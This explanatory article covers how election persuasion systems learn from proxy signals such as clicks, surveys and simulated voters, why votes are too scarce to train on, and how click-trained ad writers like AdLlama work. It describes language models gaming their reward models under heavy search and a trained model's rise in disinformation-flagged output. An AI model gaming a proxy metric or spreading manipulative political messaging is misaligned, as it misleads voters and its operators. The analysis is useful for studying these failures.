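# Proxy signals for persuasion-optimizing systems: what they learn from and how the signals diverge from votes

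## What a persuasion-optimizing system is and what it measures

A persuasion-optimizing system, or persuasion optimizer, changes its messages or its choice of recipients according to measured responses. It can be automatic or partly human. In elections, it is usually run by a campaign, a party or an outside group to change how people vote or whether they vote. The system cannot observe how anyone voted, because ballots are secret. Elections are also rare, and the count arrives only after the campaign is over. The system therefore works from substitutes: clicks, replies, donations, survey answers, or another computer model's prediction of what a voter would do.

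*How AI Could Take Over Elections—And Undermine Democracy*, an essay published in Scientific American after a US Senate hearing in May 2023, gave an early popular account of the idea. In it, a political scientist and a legal scholar imagined a machine called Clogger, whose only objective was to make its client win. Clogger would use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a computer acts, gets feedback and adjusts. The method needs feedback after each trial, but the essay does not explain how Clogger would find out how anybody voted. A real system needs some source of feedback, and that source largely determines what the system gets good at.

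A lot of money already goes into online political messages. According to the Brennan Center's *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025), Meta took more than $1 billion in 2024, Google $846 million, Snap $27 million and X $24 million. The true total is higher, since no US law requires platforms to publish this information and some publish none. In June, Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026) reported that the ad-tracking firm AdImpact projected $1.6 billion in spending on Facebook, Google, Snapchat and X for the 2026 midterms. Midterm spending in all media passed $12 billion, 8% more than in 2024, according to Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026).

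### The loop, in an invented campaign

Suppose Ellen Marsh is challenging an incumbent for a seat in the US House. On Monday her staff write four versions of an online ad. Version A is about a maternity ward that is due to close, B is about property tax, C attacks the incumbent for missing votes in Congress, and D introduces Marsh as a former nurse. The staff pick 40,000 voters with no party registration and randomly split them into four groups of 10,000. Each person in a group sees that group's version once. By Tuesday night, A has 210 clicks, B has 180, C has 340 and D has 150. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared, so C has a rate of 3.4%.

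On Wednesday the staff drop B and D, move most of the money to C, and write three more attack ads like it. People over 50 clicked about twice as often as younger people, so the staff send the next batch mostly to the older group. They then repeat the whole loop, which is to write variants, choose recipients, deliver the ads, record responses, and update.

After a few rounds, Marsh has ads that older voters click on often, but her target outcome, the thing the operator is trying to change, is votes. For a registration drive or a get-out-the-vote group, the target outcome would be turnout. The click is a proxy signal, a measurement used in place of the target outcome because it is faster, cheaper or more plentiful. Nothing in the loop compares clicks with votes. If people click on C because they enjoy seeing the incumbent embarrassed, and would have voted for Marsh anyway, the click-through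 rate can keep rising for weeks without gaining her a vote.

### Who or what runs it

Marsh's staff ran the loop by hand, and many real campaigns do something similar with surveys instead of clicks. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyzed 146 such experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 respondents through the company Swayable. Future Forward, a large outside group that backed Kamala Harris in 2024, also used survey tests to choose its ads. The practice seems to have spread since, though the evidence comes partly from the vendor. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, Swayable counts "the overwhelming majority of battleground district congressional campaigns" among its 2025 clients.

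An advertising platform can run much of the loop without staff. The advertiser sets an "optimization goal", as Facebook's developer page *Bidding* calls it, and the platform delivers the ads to meet that goal. According to an Instagram help page, an auction decides which ad a user sees by ranking the candidate ads on a total value score, which combines the advertiser's bid, a quality score, and an estimated action rate. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website or install an app. The predictions improve as more people view ads, click and buy. The wording of an ad can stay the same while its audience shifts towards people who resemble past responders. The platform could not learn to predict votes for a candidate this way, because it has no record of how anyone votes.

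Staff and platform often share the work. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign ran 5.9 million versions of its Facebook ads, compared with 66,000 for Hillary Clinton's, and spread the ones that drew the most engagement (likes, shares, comments and other visible reactions). The Star's *Trump’s campaign said it was better at Facebook. Facebook agrees* (2018) describes these figures, which come from an internal Facebook paper that Bloomberg obtained. Anchorage Daily News' *Trump campaign's embrace of Facebook shows company's growing reach in elections* (2017) reports that the campaign ran 175,000 variations on the day of the last debate and took in $9 million in donations that day. Staff could not have read that many test results one by one.

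The loop can also run during a language model's training, without real voters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave a small open model the biography of a real candidate and had it write two campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters, each a persona played by GPT-4o mini, commented on the pair and chose one. The researchers discarded the statement that the majority rejected and trained the model to write more like the other. Meta has done something comparable with real responses. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained an ad-writing model on past clicks because purchases were too sparse to learn from.

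### What a message changes

Whoever runs the loop, the quantity that matters is the treatment effect, which is the difference a message makes compared with not receiving it. If 45% of voters would back Marsh without seeing ad A and 48% would back her after seeing it, the treatment effect is 3 percentage points. Nobody can observe this effect for a single voter, who either saw the ad or did not, so estimating it requires comparing groups.

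A randomized test, often called an A/B test online, assigns people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in the message they get. Marsh's Monday experiment was a randomized test, but it measured only clicks, and every group saw an ad. It could therefore rank the four versions by click-through rate but could not show whether any of them changed anyone's mind.

That requires a control group and a question about voting. Suppose she pays for a survey that randomly shows each respondent A, C or an unrelated ad, and support for her comes out at 48%, 46% and 45%, respectively. The estimated effect is then 3 points for A and 1 point for C, which got by far the most clicks. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error on the difference between two groups is about 2.2 points, so she can't tell which ad works better. With 20,000 in each group, it falls to about half a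 point, and she can be fairly confident in the ranking. The experiments that Hewitt and colleagues collected averaged roughly 3,400 respondents each, spread over about four ads. Clicks are appealing in large part because there are enough of them to measure precisely, even though they are the wrong quantity to measure.

Researchers sometimes express treatment effects in votes. Kalla and Broockman (2017) summarize work that mostly found minimal effects from campaign contact, but they cite one US Senate race in which careful targeting produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations. Because ballots are secret, a figure like this has to come from what people told an interviewer.

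A machine can write a thousand messages in an hour, far faster than surveys can test them. A reward model, which is trained to predict a message's score, can guide the machine instead. Marsh's staff could train one on their old ads and each ad's survey result. Given a new draft, it might predict an effect of 2.1 points before any voter has read the ad. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had people in the UK discuss political issues with GPT-4o and rate their agreement with a statement before and after. They used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model to predict belief change. At each turn of a new conversation, a chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the person the one with the highest predicted effect.

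### The signals on offer

The signals differ most in how soon they arrive and in how much lies between them and a vote.

| Signal | Delay | Volume | Seen for each person? | What stands between it and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Seconds to days | Very large; about 3 per 100 ad views in the test by Jiang and colleagues | By the platform, yes; the campaign often gets only totals | Curiosity, stray taps, people who had already decided |
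| Reply or share | Minutes to days | Large for a few posts, close to nothing for most | Usually | Strong feeling in either direction; opponents reply too |
| Donation | Minutes to days | Few people, sometimes much money; Anchorage Daily News gives $9 million for one day in 2016 | Yes | Donors mostly support the candidate already |
| Survey answer | Minutes to weeks | Hundreds or thousands per test; over 500,000 in the archive of Hewitt and colleagues | Yes, for those who answer | Candor, fading, and the difference between survey takers and voters |
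| Simulated voter's choice | Seconds | As much as the computing budget allows; El and Zou used 20 personas per pair of messages | There is no person | Whether the model chooses as real voters would |
| Turnout record | Weeks to months after the election | One entry per registered voter per election | Yes, in US voter files | Which candidate the person chose; nothing, if turnout is the aim |
| Vote count | Hours to weeks after polls close | One total per precinct and contest | No | Nothing, but every other influence on the race moved the same total |

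According to the table, the fast signals have the most steps between them and the vote. Survey answers are the usual compromise between speed and closeness to the vote. They can arrive within minutes, they concern the vote itself, and comparing them with a control group's answers gives an estimate of the treatment effect. But surveys are expensive, so campaigns ration them.

### Three ways a proxy fails

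A signal may not have been caused by persuasion at all. Someone who gives Marsh $25 after reading an email had very probably made up their mind before opening it. Whether this matters depends on the operator's goal. The Brennan Center found that in the last weeks of the 2024 campaign, candidates spent 42% of their Meta ad money on raising funds and 43% on persuading people to vote for them. Donations are the goal of the fundraising ads, but a problem arises when the same staff, using the same dashboard, also let donations decide which persuasion ads to run. More data does not help, because even a million clicks from committed supporters measure only what committed supporters like. Using a control group and asking people about their vote would quickly expose the problem.

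Other signals, such as a survey taken right after a message, measure a real change of opinion, but that change may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If every message loses the same share of its effect, the best message in the survey is still the best on election day, and the operator has only overestimated the gain. But if messages fade at different rates, the ranking can change. Suppose one ad moves opinion by 3 points and keeps a fifth of that until election day, while another moves it by 2 points and keeps half. The first ad does better in the survey, but by election day its effect is 0.6 points, compared with 1 point for the second. The operator can detect this only by measuring opinion again later.

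The remaining failure is the hardest to see in advance, because the proxy can pass every check before the loop starts. Say Marsh's reward model is usually within a point of the truth on ads of the kind her staff write. She connects it to a language model, generates 10,000 drafts and keeps the one with the highest predicted effect. That draft may well be persuasive, but it is also likely to be one of the reward model's biggest mistakes, because overestimating a draft raises its rank just as real persuasiveness does. As the search gets larger, error tends to make up more of the winning score. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become a worse guide once someone optimizes it.

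Detecting a divergence between a proxy signal and votes requires a measurement that wasn't used in the optimization, and such measurements are often missing. After training, the better of El and Zou's two models on the election task won about 55% of simulated votes against its untrained version. The simulated voters were personas played by the same model that had supplied the training signal. Over the same training, the share of the model's statements that GPT-4o flagged for disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. El and Zou tested only one task on real people, writing sales copy for consumer electronics, and they preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons.

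## Why election results are too few and too late to learn from

Election results are the natural check on a proxy signal, but because ballots are secret, officials can publish only totals. In most countries, the precinct is the smallest area with its own total, according to *I'd Be Surprisingly Good for You*, a paper on how political information spreads among voters.

Suppose a precinct in Ellen Marsh's district split 400 to 400 last time and now goes 412 to 388 in her favor. The count doesn't show whether twelve people switched sides, or twelve of the incumbent's supporters stayed home and twelve new voters turned out for Marsh.

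US campaigns can see a little more than that. States record who is registered and who voted in each election, and companies such as TargetSmart build voter files from those records. The file for this precinct would show whether twelve people dropped out and twelve others came in, but not whom any of them preferred. Party registration, where it exists, is a rough guide to preference. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, had no party registration for 72% of the voters they studied, so they used a statistical model to estimate how much each person supported Donald Trump.

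### One result for thousands of choices

By November, Marsh's staff have made thousands of decisions about what to say, to whom, when, and how much to spend on it. Then they learn that she got 49.2% of the vote. Reinforcement learning researchers call working out which action produced a reward "credit assignment", and it can't be done from a single election total. Even ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 different campaigns, and Marsh ran one of them. Perhaps ad A gained her half a point, ad C lost her half a point, and the national mood lowered her share by two points, but many other combinations would produce the same 49.2%. Whether she won or lost is even less informative, since it could settle at most one yes-or-no question, and only if nothing else had affected the race.

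A program learning chess has the same problem after a lost game, but it can play another million games. Marsh can run again in two years, with a different economy, a different electorate and perhaps a different opponent. Businesses that wait a long time for outcomes often forecast them from early results, but they have to check those forecasts against real outcomes, and elections provide too few.

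A randomized test solves part of this problem, because the national mood affects both groups about equally. A campaign can run many such tests during one election. The remaining question is how many people each test needs.

### How large a test has to be

A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level. If the effect is real and as large as expected, the test should detect it four times out of five, and if there is no effect, it should give a false alarm only one time in twenty. To compare two percentages, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

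n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group with the outcome, such as a vote for Marsh. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets is the noise, which is greatest when an outcome is close to 50/50. The formula assumes that observations are independent, so it gives too small a sample size when they aren't, as with several ad views by one person or neighbors who talk to each other.

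Suppose an ad would raise Marsh's share from 50% to 50.5%. The first term is about 7.85, the brackets come to about 0.5, and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each group needs about 157,000 people. The two groups together would include roughly everyone who votes in a US House race, and the test would only show whether the ad works at all. To choose between two ads whose effects differ by 0.1 points, she needs 25 times as many people, because the difference is one-fifth the size. That is about 3.9 million people per group, or about five times the population of her district.

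Changes in clicks are much easier to detect than changes in votes. Detecting a rise in click-through rate from 3.1% to 3.3% takes about 121,600 ad views per group. The noise term is about an eighth as large as for a close vote, and the same person can supply more than one view. Political ads on Meta's platforms cost an average of $25.10 per thousand views in 2020, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026). At that price, both groups together would cost Marsh about $6,100, and she could have the answer within days.

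| What the test has to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| An ad that moves a 50/50 vote by 0.5 points | 157,000 voters |
| Two ads whose effects on the vote differ by 0.1 points | 3.9 million voters |
| A rise in click-through rate from 3.1% to 3.3% | 121,600 ad views |
| A retail ad that raises average sales by $0.35 | 721,000 customers |

The last row comes from commercial advertising, which has the same problem even without a secret ballot. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 randomized tests by large US retailers and financial firms, most of them with millions of customers. The ads cost $2.8 million in total. The median confidence interval for the return on ad spending was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical advertiser couldn't tell a very good investment from a bad one.

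An earlier version, Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical retail campaign. The ads cost 14 cents per person, so with a gross margin of 50%, they have to raise sales by 35 cents per person to return 25%. People spend $7 on average during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few buy a lot. With 200,000 people split evenly, the test would miss the 25% return 74% of the time, even by a more lenient standard than the one above. (The table's 721,000 comes from the same formula, with the variance of sales in place of the brackets.) Only three of the 25 real tests were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could distinguish a 10% return from zero.

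Those firms could match each customer's purchases with the ads the customer saw. Campaigns can't do this with votes because ballots are secret, and this is a bigger obstacle here than noise. If they could, votes would be a slightly better signal than sales. An effect of half a percentage point is 1% of the standard deviation of a yes-or-no vote in an even race, while 35 cents is about half of 1% of the standard deviation of sales.

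### Experiments that reached votes or turnout

Kalla and Broockman tried to measure how campaigns affect real elections by combining 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In the existing experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Individual studies were often much less precise. The interval for one canvassing study ran from −64 to 112 points, which includes impossible effects above 100.

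Kalla and Broockman ran nine studies of their own with a national door-to-door canvassing organization in 2015 and 2016. In the randomized studies, voters first took what looked like a general opinion survey. Canvassers then gave some of them a persuasive message and others an unrelated one, and everyone who answered the door received a follow-up survey. This design gave about ten times as much statistical information on personal contact in general elections as all earlier work combined. Even so, the pooled effect near election day was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. All nine studies measured the outcome by voters' survey answers.

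One experiment did use official votes. For *How Do Voters Respond to Information?*, Kendall, Nannicini and Trebbi (2014) persuaded the mayor of Arezzo, in Italy, to randomize part of his 2011 reelection campaign. They divided the city's 95 precincts into four groups, which received a message about the mayor's competence, a message about his left-wing values, both messages, or neither. In precincts where voters got the competence message by both mail and phone, the mayor's official vote share was 4.1 points higher than in the precincts without messages. The values message had a much smaller effect, as did mail alone.

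The same comparison in a survey gave an effect of 9.5 points. Both the survey and the actual votes showed that the competence message worked, but the survey estimate was more than twice as large. The people who tell an interviewer how they voted are not a random sample, and Kendall and colleagues had to correct for this in their model of voters.

Arezzo also shows that a campaign may have little use for such a result. The mayor agreed to the experiment partly because Italian cities hold a runoff two weeks after the first round if no candidate gets more than half the vote. He could have used the first-round results to choose his message for the second. There was no second round, so the best available measurement of what moved his voters came after the campaign was over.

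Turnout is easier to study because the voter file records it person by person. In 2020, Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online ads against Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. Aggarwal and colleagues compared turnout among 1,711,547 voters randomly assigned to the ads and 287,735 randomly excluded from them. The people Acronym could match to online accounts saw an average of 754 of its ads. The effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12, so a test of this size could reliably detect an average change of about a third of a point.

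That average concealed a small difference between the two sides. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom the model scored as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The 0.7-point gap was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.036). *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'* (Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these estimates from the original data and found larger effects with a different statistical method. An optimizer that rewarded total turnout would have scored the program as worthless, even though both changes probably helped Biden. The voter file also didn't show why turnout fell among Trump leaners. They may have come to think less of him or just lost interest.

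Acronym ran 536 different ads, but the experiment produced only one comparison for all of them. If it had divided the two million voters equally among the ads, each ad would have had about 3,700 people. With groups that small, the test could reliably tell two ads apart only if their effects on turnout differed by about 3.2 percentage points. No one has found average effects near that size for this program.

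The experiment almost failed because Acronym had saved the list of people who were not to see its ads, but not the full list of those who were. An employee happened to keep a copy of part of the second list, so the analysis covers only voters aged 18 to 55 who met a few other conditions.

Allcott and colleagues tested the effect of political advertising as a whole. For the last six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta removed every political ad from the feeds of randomly chosen participants and showed them other ads instead. The study included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. The researchers found no detectable effect on turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. They could check turnout and donations against official records, but had to ask participants how they voted.

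Allcott and colleagues estimated that, among Facebook users, seeing the ads gained the candidate of the user's own party 2 net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. (A switch from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes.) Given what the ads cost, the data rule out an effect larger than about 30 net votes per $1,000. The paper cites an estimate of six votes per $1,000 for television, so the result is consistent with ads that were five times as effective as television and with ads that had no effect. That range is too wide for a campaign to decide whether to buy the ads or which ones to choose.

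A group that aims to raise turnout can learn more from elections. Progressive Turnout Project, whose volunteers sent more than 41 million handwritten postcards to swing-state voters from 2020 on, ran five field experiments with The Movement Cooperative. By the two groups' own account, the postcards raised turnout in all five, and wording that applied social pressure raised it more. Their paper *Optimizing Two Waves of People-Powered Postcards* (2023) describes the test they designed next, which covered 5.3 million voters in 2022. This process optimizes for turnout using turnout itself as the signal, but it is very slow because each round has to wait for an election.

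### Could precincts or many elections supply the signal?

An operator could still try to learn from official results by sending ad A to some precincts and ad B to others, then comparing the vote totals. Precinct totals are real votes, and there are many precincts.

Precinct-randomized experiments can sometimes measure persuasion from election results. Rogers and Middleton published one in 2015 on mail about twelve ballot measures, which Kalla and Broockman included in their review. The estimated effects ranged from −0.25 to 2.8 points, and nine of the twelve were clearly above zero. But voters are easier to move on ballot measures because the measures have no party label. In the same review, precinct-randomized experiments in general elections for office had an average effect of −0.02 points.

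Detecting a small effect takes many more voters with precinct totals than with individual votes. Suppose Marsh's district has 400 precincts with 800 voters each, and she assigns half of the precincts to an ad. Past results predict each precinct's vote with a typical error of 4 points, because of local events such as a factory closing or a popular councilwoman endorsing someone. With 200 precincts on each side, the smallest effect she can reliably detect is about 1.1 points. To detect half a point, she would need about 2,000 precincts, or 1.6 million voters, roughly five times as many as if she could see individual votes. This is because the same local events affect everyone in a precinct, so its 800 voters provide much less information than 800 independent observations.

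Real experiments have had this problem. Allcott and colleagues put several ad studies on a common scale of votes per thousand ad views. Two precinct-level experiments, in Florida and Mexico, had standard errors of about 8 and 14 votes. Their own study, which used individual survey answers, had a standard error of 0.2 or 0.5, depending on which ads count as presidential. Results for whole areas can be fairly precise, since an experiment that compared postal districts in Berlin had a standard error of about 0.7. Even so, its estimate of 0.9 votes was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

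Online ads also don't follow precinct boundaries very closely, and people in one precinct talk to people in the next. When ads or conversations cross a boundary, they make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Conversations within a precinct aren't a problem, because a campaign wants to count the votes it gains secondhand.

Pooling elections would provide more data, but the method matters. A crude method is to compare races in which campaigns used one kind of ad with races in which they used another. Suppose forecasts for House races typically miss by 3 points. Even with ads assigned to campaigns at random, detecting a half-point difference between the ads would take about 565 races per group, or three elections with all 435 districts taking part every two years. Detecting a 0.1-point difference would take about 130 years.

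Combining both ideas makes the test far more powerful. A national party could randomize messages by precinct in every House race at once. If every district were like Marsh's, there would be 174,000 precincts, or 17,400 for each of ten messages. The party could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.12 points between any two messages chosen in advance. In principle, this meets the statistical objection, at least for a handful of messages. But the measured difference would be smaller than the true difference in the messages' effects, because many people never see an ad aimed at them. Facebook could match only 60% of Acronym's target voters. If an ad reaches 60% of a precinct, the measured difference is only 60% of the true one, and the test needs 2.8 times as many precincts to detect it.

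The party would also have to assume that what worked in one election will work in the next. Kalla and Broockman found that the effect of canvassing can change even within a single race. In Ohio in 2016, door-to-door conversations in late August raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations. When the same organization canvassed in the final weeks, it had no detectable effect on that race. Pooling results from several elections can show that a type of contact works on average, but the best message for the coming election may be one that did poorly before.

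The national experiment can also test only messages that make sense everywhere, such as a general appeal about taxes or health care that could go to thousands of precincts in every state. It could not test Marsh's ad about the maternity ward, because the ward is in her district and only her voters stand to lose it.

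## Clicks as the reward for writing messages

Ad-writing systems have learned from clicks for years. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a 2019 system whose reward was another model's prediction of the click-through rate. The best-documented example since then is AdLlama, Meta's ad-writing model, which Jiang and colleagues described in July 2025.

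### How AdLlama learned from clicks

AdLlama suggests rewrites of an advertiser's text inside Meta's ad-buying software. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of the text at once. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It was trained to imitate sample rewrites that followed instructions such as "make actionable" or "paraphrase and shorten", and the training did not take into account how well ads performed.

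To account for how ads performed, Jiang and colleagues used ads for which advertisers had written several texts by hand. Each ad's image, title and targeting criteria stayed the same while the text changed. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, paired texts from the same ad, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. This gave them about 7 million pairs.

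The researchers used pairs of texts because click-through rates depend on many things besides wording. People click on restaurant ads and real estate ads at very different rates, for example, and comparing two texts for the same restaurant keeps the type of business constant. They also tried a model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

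Even so, some of the preferences are probably wrong. Meta's delivery system decides who sees which text, so two texts with the same targeting criteria may have reached different people. The better text can also lose by chance. With 2,000 views each, a text with a true click-through rate of 3.3% would beat one with a true rate of 3.1% only about 64% of the time.

The next step was to train a reward model on these pairs. Its scores, r, translate into a probability that one text will get a higher click-through rate than another:

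P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a 50% probability of winning, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. The trained reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes a rewrite, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring rewrites more likely. The algorithm maximizes the average of

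r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's text and y is the rewrite. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The starting model is an improved version of the imitation model. The weights of the two penalties are β and α.

The reward trains the model to write text that should get clicks. The KL penalty discourages strange text that the reward model can score highly because it learned only from ads written by people. The length penalty was added because the model tended to write ads that were too long. If α were 0.01, another 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) would have to raise the score by half a point to be worth adding. Long training still produced repetitive or irrelevant text, so the researchers chose a version from before that happened.

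AdLlama went through only one round of training on clicks. It learned from clicks on old ads, and nobody used the clicks on its own ads to train it further.

### What the test measured

For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta gave AdLlama to 17,217 randomly chosen US advertisers and the improved imitation model to 17,632 others. The two groups created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjustment for differences such as past click-through rates, the AdLlama group's click-through rate was 6.7% higher, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama very probably raised the click-through rate, but the size of the increase is unclear.

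Meta randomized advertisers rather than texts, so the 6.7% figure measures the effect of having AdLlama, and better wording is only part of that effect. Advertisers with the tool created about as many ads as the others but 18.5% more text variations, which gave the delivery system more texts to choose from. They also picked which suggestions to run.

In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues call click-through rate a proxy for the "true goal" of purchases per view, which is much noisier because purchases are rare. Suppose one view in 10,000 leads to a purchase. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a 6.7% rise in purchases would take about 36 million views per group, compared with 121,600 for a similar rise in clicks.

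The test results cover clicks, views, ads and variations, but not purchases. The researchers describe the increase in clicks as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which follows only if the additional clicks lead to purchases. Suppose 100,000 views bring 3,100 clicks without AdLlama and 3,300 with it, and 5% of the people who click without AdLlama buy something, which makes 155 sales. Sales rise to 165 if the 200 additional clickers buy at the same rate, but if none of them buy, sales stay at 155 and an advertiser who pays by the click is worse off.

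Developers of similar systems disagree about whether clicks are a sufficient reward. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) uses click-through rate as the whole objective and counts a text as a success if it beats the human-written text for the same item. *RELATE* (2026) adds conversion rate, quality and diversity to the reward. An online shop can measure conversions because it knows who bought something, but a campaign doesn't know how each person voted.

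### Do clicks lead to purchases?

*Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising: Forget the Click, but There Are Good Proxies* (Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues, 2015) covers 58 campaigns that ran in 2011. Dalessandro and colleagues showed ads to randomly chosen web users and recorded who clicked, who visited the brand's website and who bought something within a week. About half of the campaigns had less than one purchase per million ads.

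For each campaign, the researchers trained three models to pick out likely buyers, one from clicks, one from site visits and one from purchases. They then tested how well each model ranked buyers above everyone else, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The click models averaged 0.49. The purchase models averaged only 0.53 because they had so few purchases to learn from. The site-visit models did best. The fifth of people ranked highest by the click models included 9% fewer buyers than a random fifth, while the fifth ranked highest by the site-visit models included 61% more.

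A substitute can be better training data than the real outcome if it is common enough and closely enough related to that outcome. Site visits met both conditions, while clicks were common but almost unrelated to buying. Dalessandro and colleagues suspect that the industry caused this by judging ads by clicks for years, which encouraged flashy ads that attracted clicks from anyone. Their experiment concerns which people to reach, so it does not test whether, of two texts, the one that gets more clicks also sells more.

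They also point out that clicks cannot measure a treatment effect, even with more data, because people in a control group never see the ad and so cannot click on it. Those people can still visit the brand's website, so site visits allow a comparison.

Clicks also don't capture any effect ads have on people who never click. Yahoo and a large retailer ran a randomized experiment with 1.6 million of the retailer's customers, and the ads raised purchases by about 5%, with 93% of the increase in physical stores. Only 7.2% of the people who saw the ads clicked on one. The average increase in spending was more than three times as large among people who clicked as among those who didn't, but 78% of the total increase came from people who never clicked, because there were so many more of them.

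The split between clickers and the rest is less reliable than the overall result, because people chose whether to click. Someone already planning to buy is more likely to click, so this calculation may include purchases that clickers would have made anyway. In that case, the true share from people who never clicked would be higher than 78%.

The same arithmetic applies to votes. If c is the share of viewers who click, then

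average effect = c × (effect on clickers) + (1 − c) × (effect on everyone else)

In Marsh's test, 3.4% of viewers clicked on C, the attack ad, and 2.1% clicked on A, the ad about the maternity ward. Suppose both ads raise support by 10 points among people who click, which would be a large effect. C's lead in clicks then adds 0.13 points of support overall. If A works better than C by just 0.14 points among the roughly 97% who see the ad without clicking, C's advantage is gone, and clicks don't directly measure the effect on those people.

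More recently, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) measured the cost of using clicks in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*. They experimented on live Facebook and Instagram campaigns by more than 70,000 advertisers. Meta normally showed these ads to the people it thought most likely to buy. For a small part of each campaign, the researchers had Meta target likely clickers instead. In both cases, they withheld the ads from randomly chosen users so they could count the customers gained because of the ads.

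The median cost of gaining a customer was $38.16 with delivery based on purchases and $49.93 with delivery based on clicks, 31% more. About 90% of advertisers did worse with clicks. The wording of the ads was the same under both methods, and only who saw them changed. There was no group with random delivery, so the ads may have gained customers under click-based delivery without any help from the click signal.

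*Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) comes closer to answering the question AdLlama leaves open, because it tracks what happens after presentation wins a click. When a product stands out visually from the others on a page of search results, more shoppers click on it, but each click is about 7% less likely to lead to a purchase or an addition to the cart. This roughly cancels the gain in clicks, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small net benefit. Shoppers who click only because a product caught their eye are probably less interested in it than those who were looking for it.

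If AdLlama's clicks lost value at the same rate, even that small decline would cancel its entire 6.7% gain. There is no particular reason to expect ad text to match that rate.

### What wording wins clicks

Upworthy, a US website that became famous in the 2010s for its viral headlines, tested several headlines for the same story on its visitors and recorded which ones drew clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 12,448 of these tests, with about 53,700 headlines and 2.8 million clicks.

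In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would raise an average headline's click-through rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. The effect on one headline is tiny, but a system that keeps choosing the headlines with the most clicks will favor negative words every time. Negative words had the strongest effect in stories about government and the economy, which make up much of what campaigns talk about.

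Words associated with sadness raised clicks, while words associated with fear or joy lowered them. The result for anger was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues had expected both fear and anger to raise clicks, partly because earlier studies had linked those emotions to sharing. They suggest that people share in public, with their image in mind, but click in private. If so, a model trained on clicks would learn to write differently from one trained on shares.

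Clicks also reward features of style. Matias (2024) summarizes another team's comparison of 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines, in which pronouns like "I", "she" and "they" raised the click-through rate and "we" lowered it. Candidates often say "we", and a model trained on clicks would tend to cut it, whether or not it helps to persuade anyone. Longer headlines got more clicks in both studies. This may be related to AdLlama's tendency to write too much, although errors in its reward model could also have caused that.

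A headline can change what a story seems to be about. In one test, two headlines led to the same story. One told readers to imagine being raped at work and got a click-through rate of 0.92%, while the other appealed to supporters of the troops and got 0.21%. An optimizer would drop the second headline without checking who had clicked on it or whether they were the readers it was most important to reach.

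Later Upworthy stories got fewer clicks than early ones, and Robertson and colleagues think Upworthy's style may have worked best while it was new. A model trained on the early results would have overestimated how well that style would do later.

Matias, who helped create the archive, reported that 22% of the tests may not have been properly randomized. The likely cause was a cache, which stored copies of web pages and seems to have shown everyone the same headline until the copy expired. When Robertson and colleagues left these tests out, their results barely changed.

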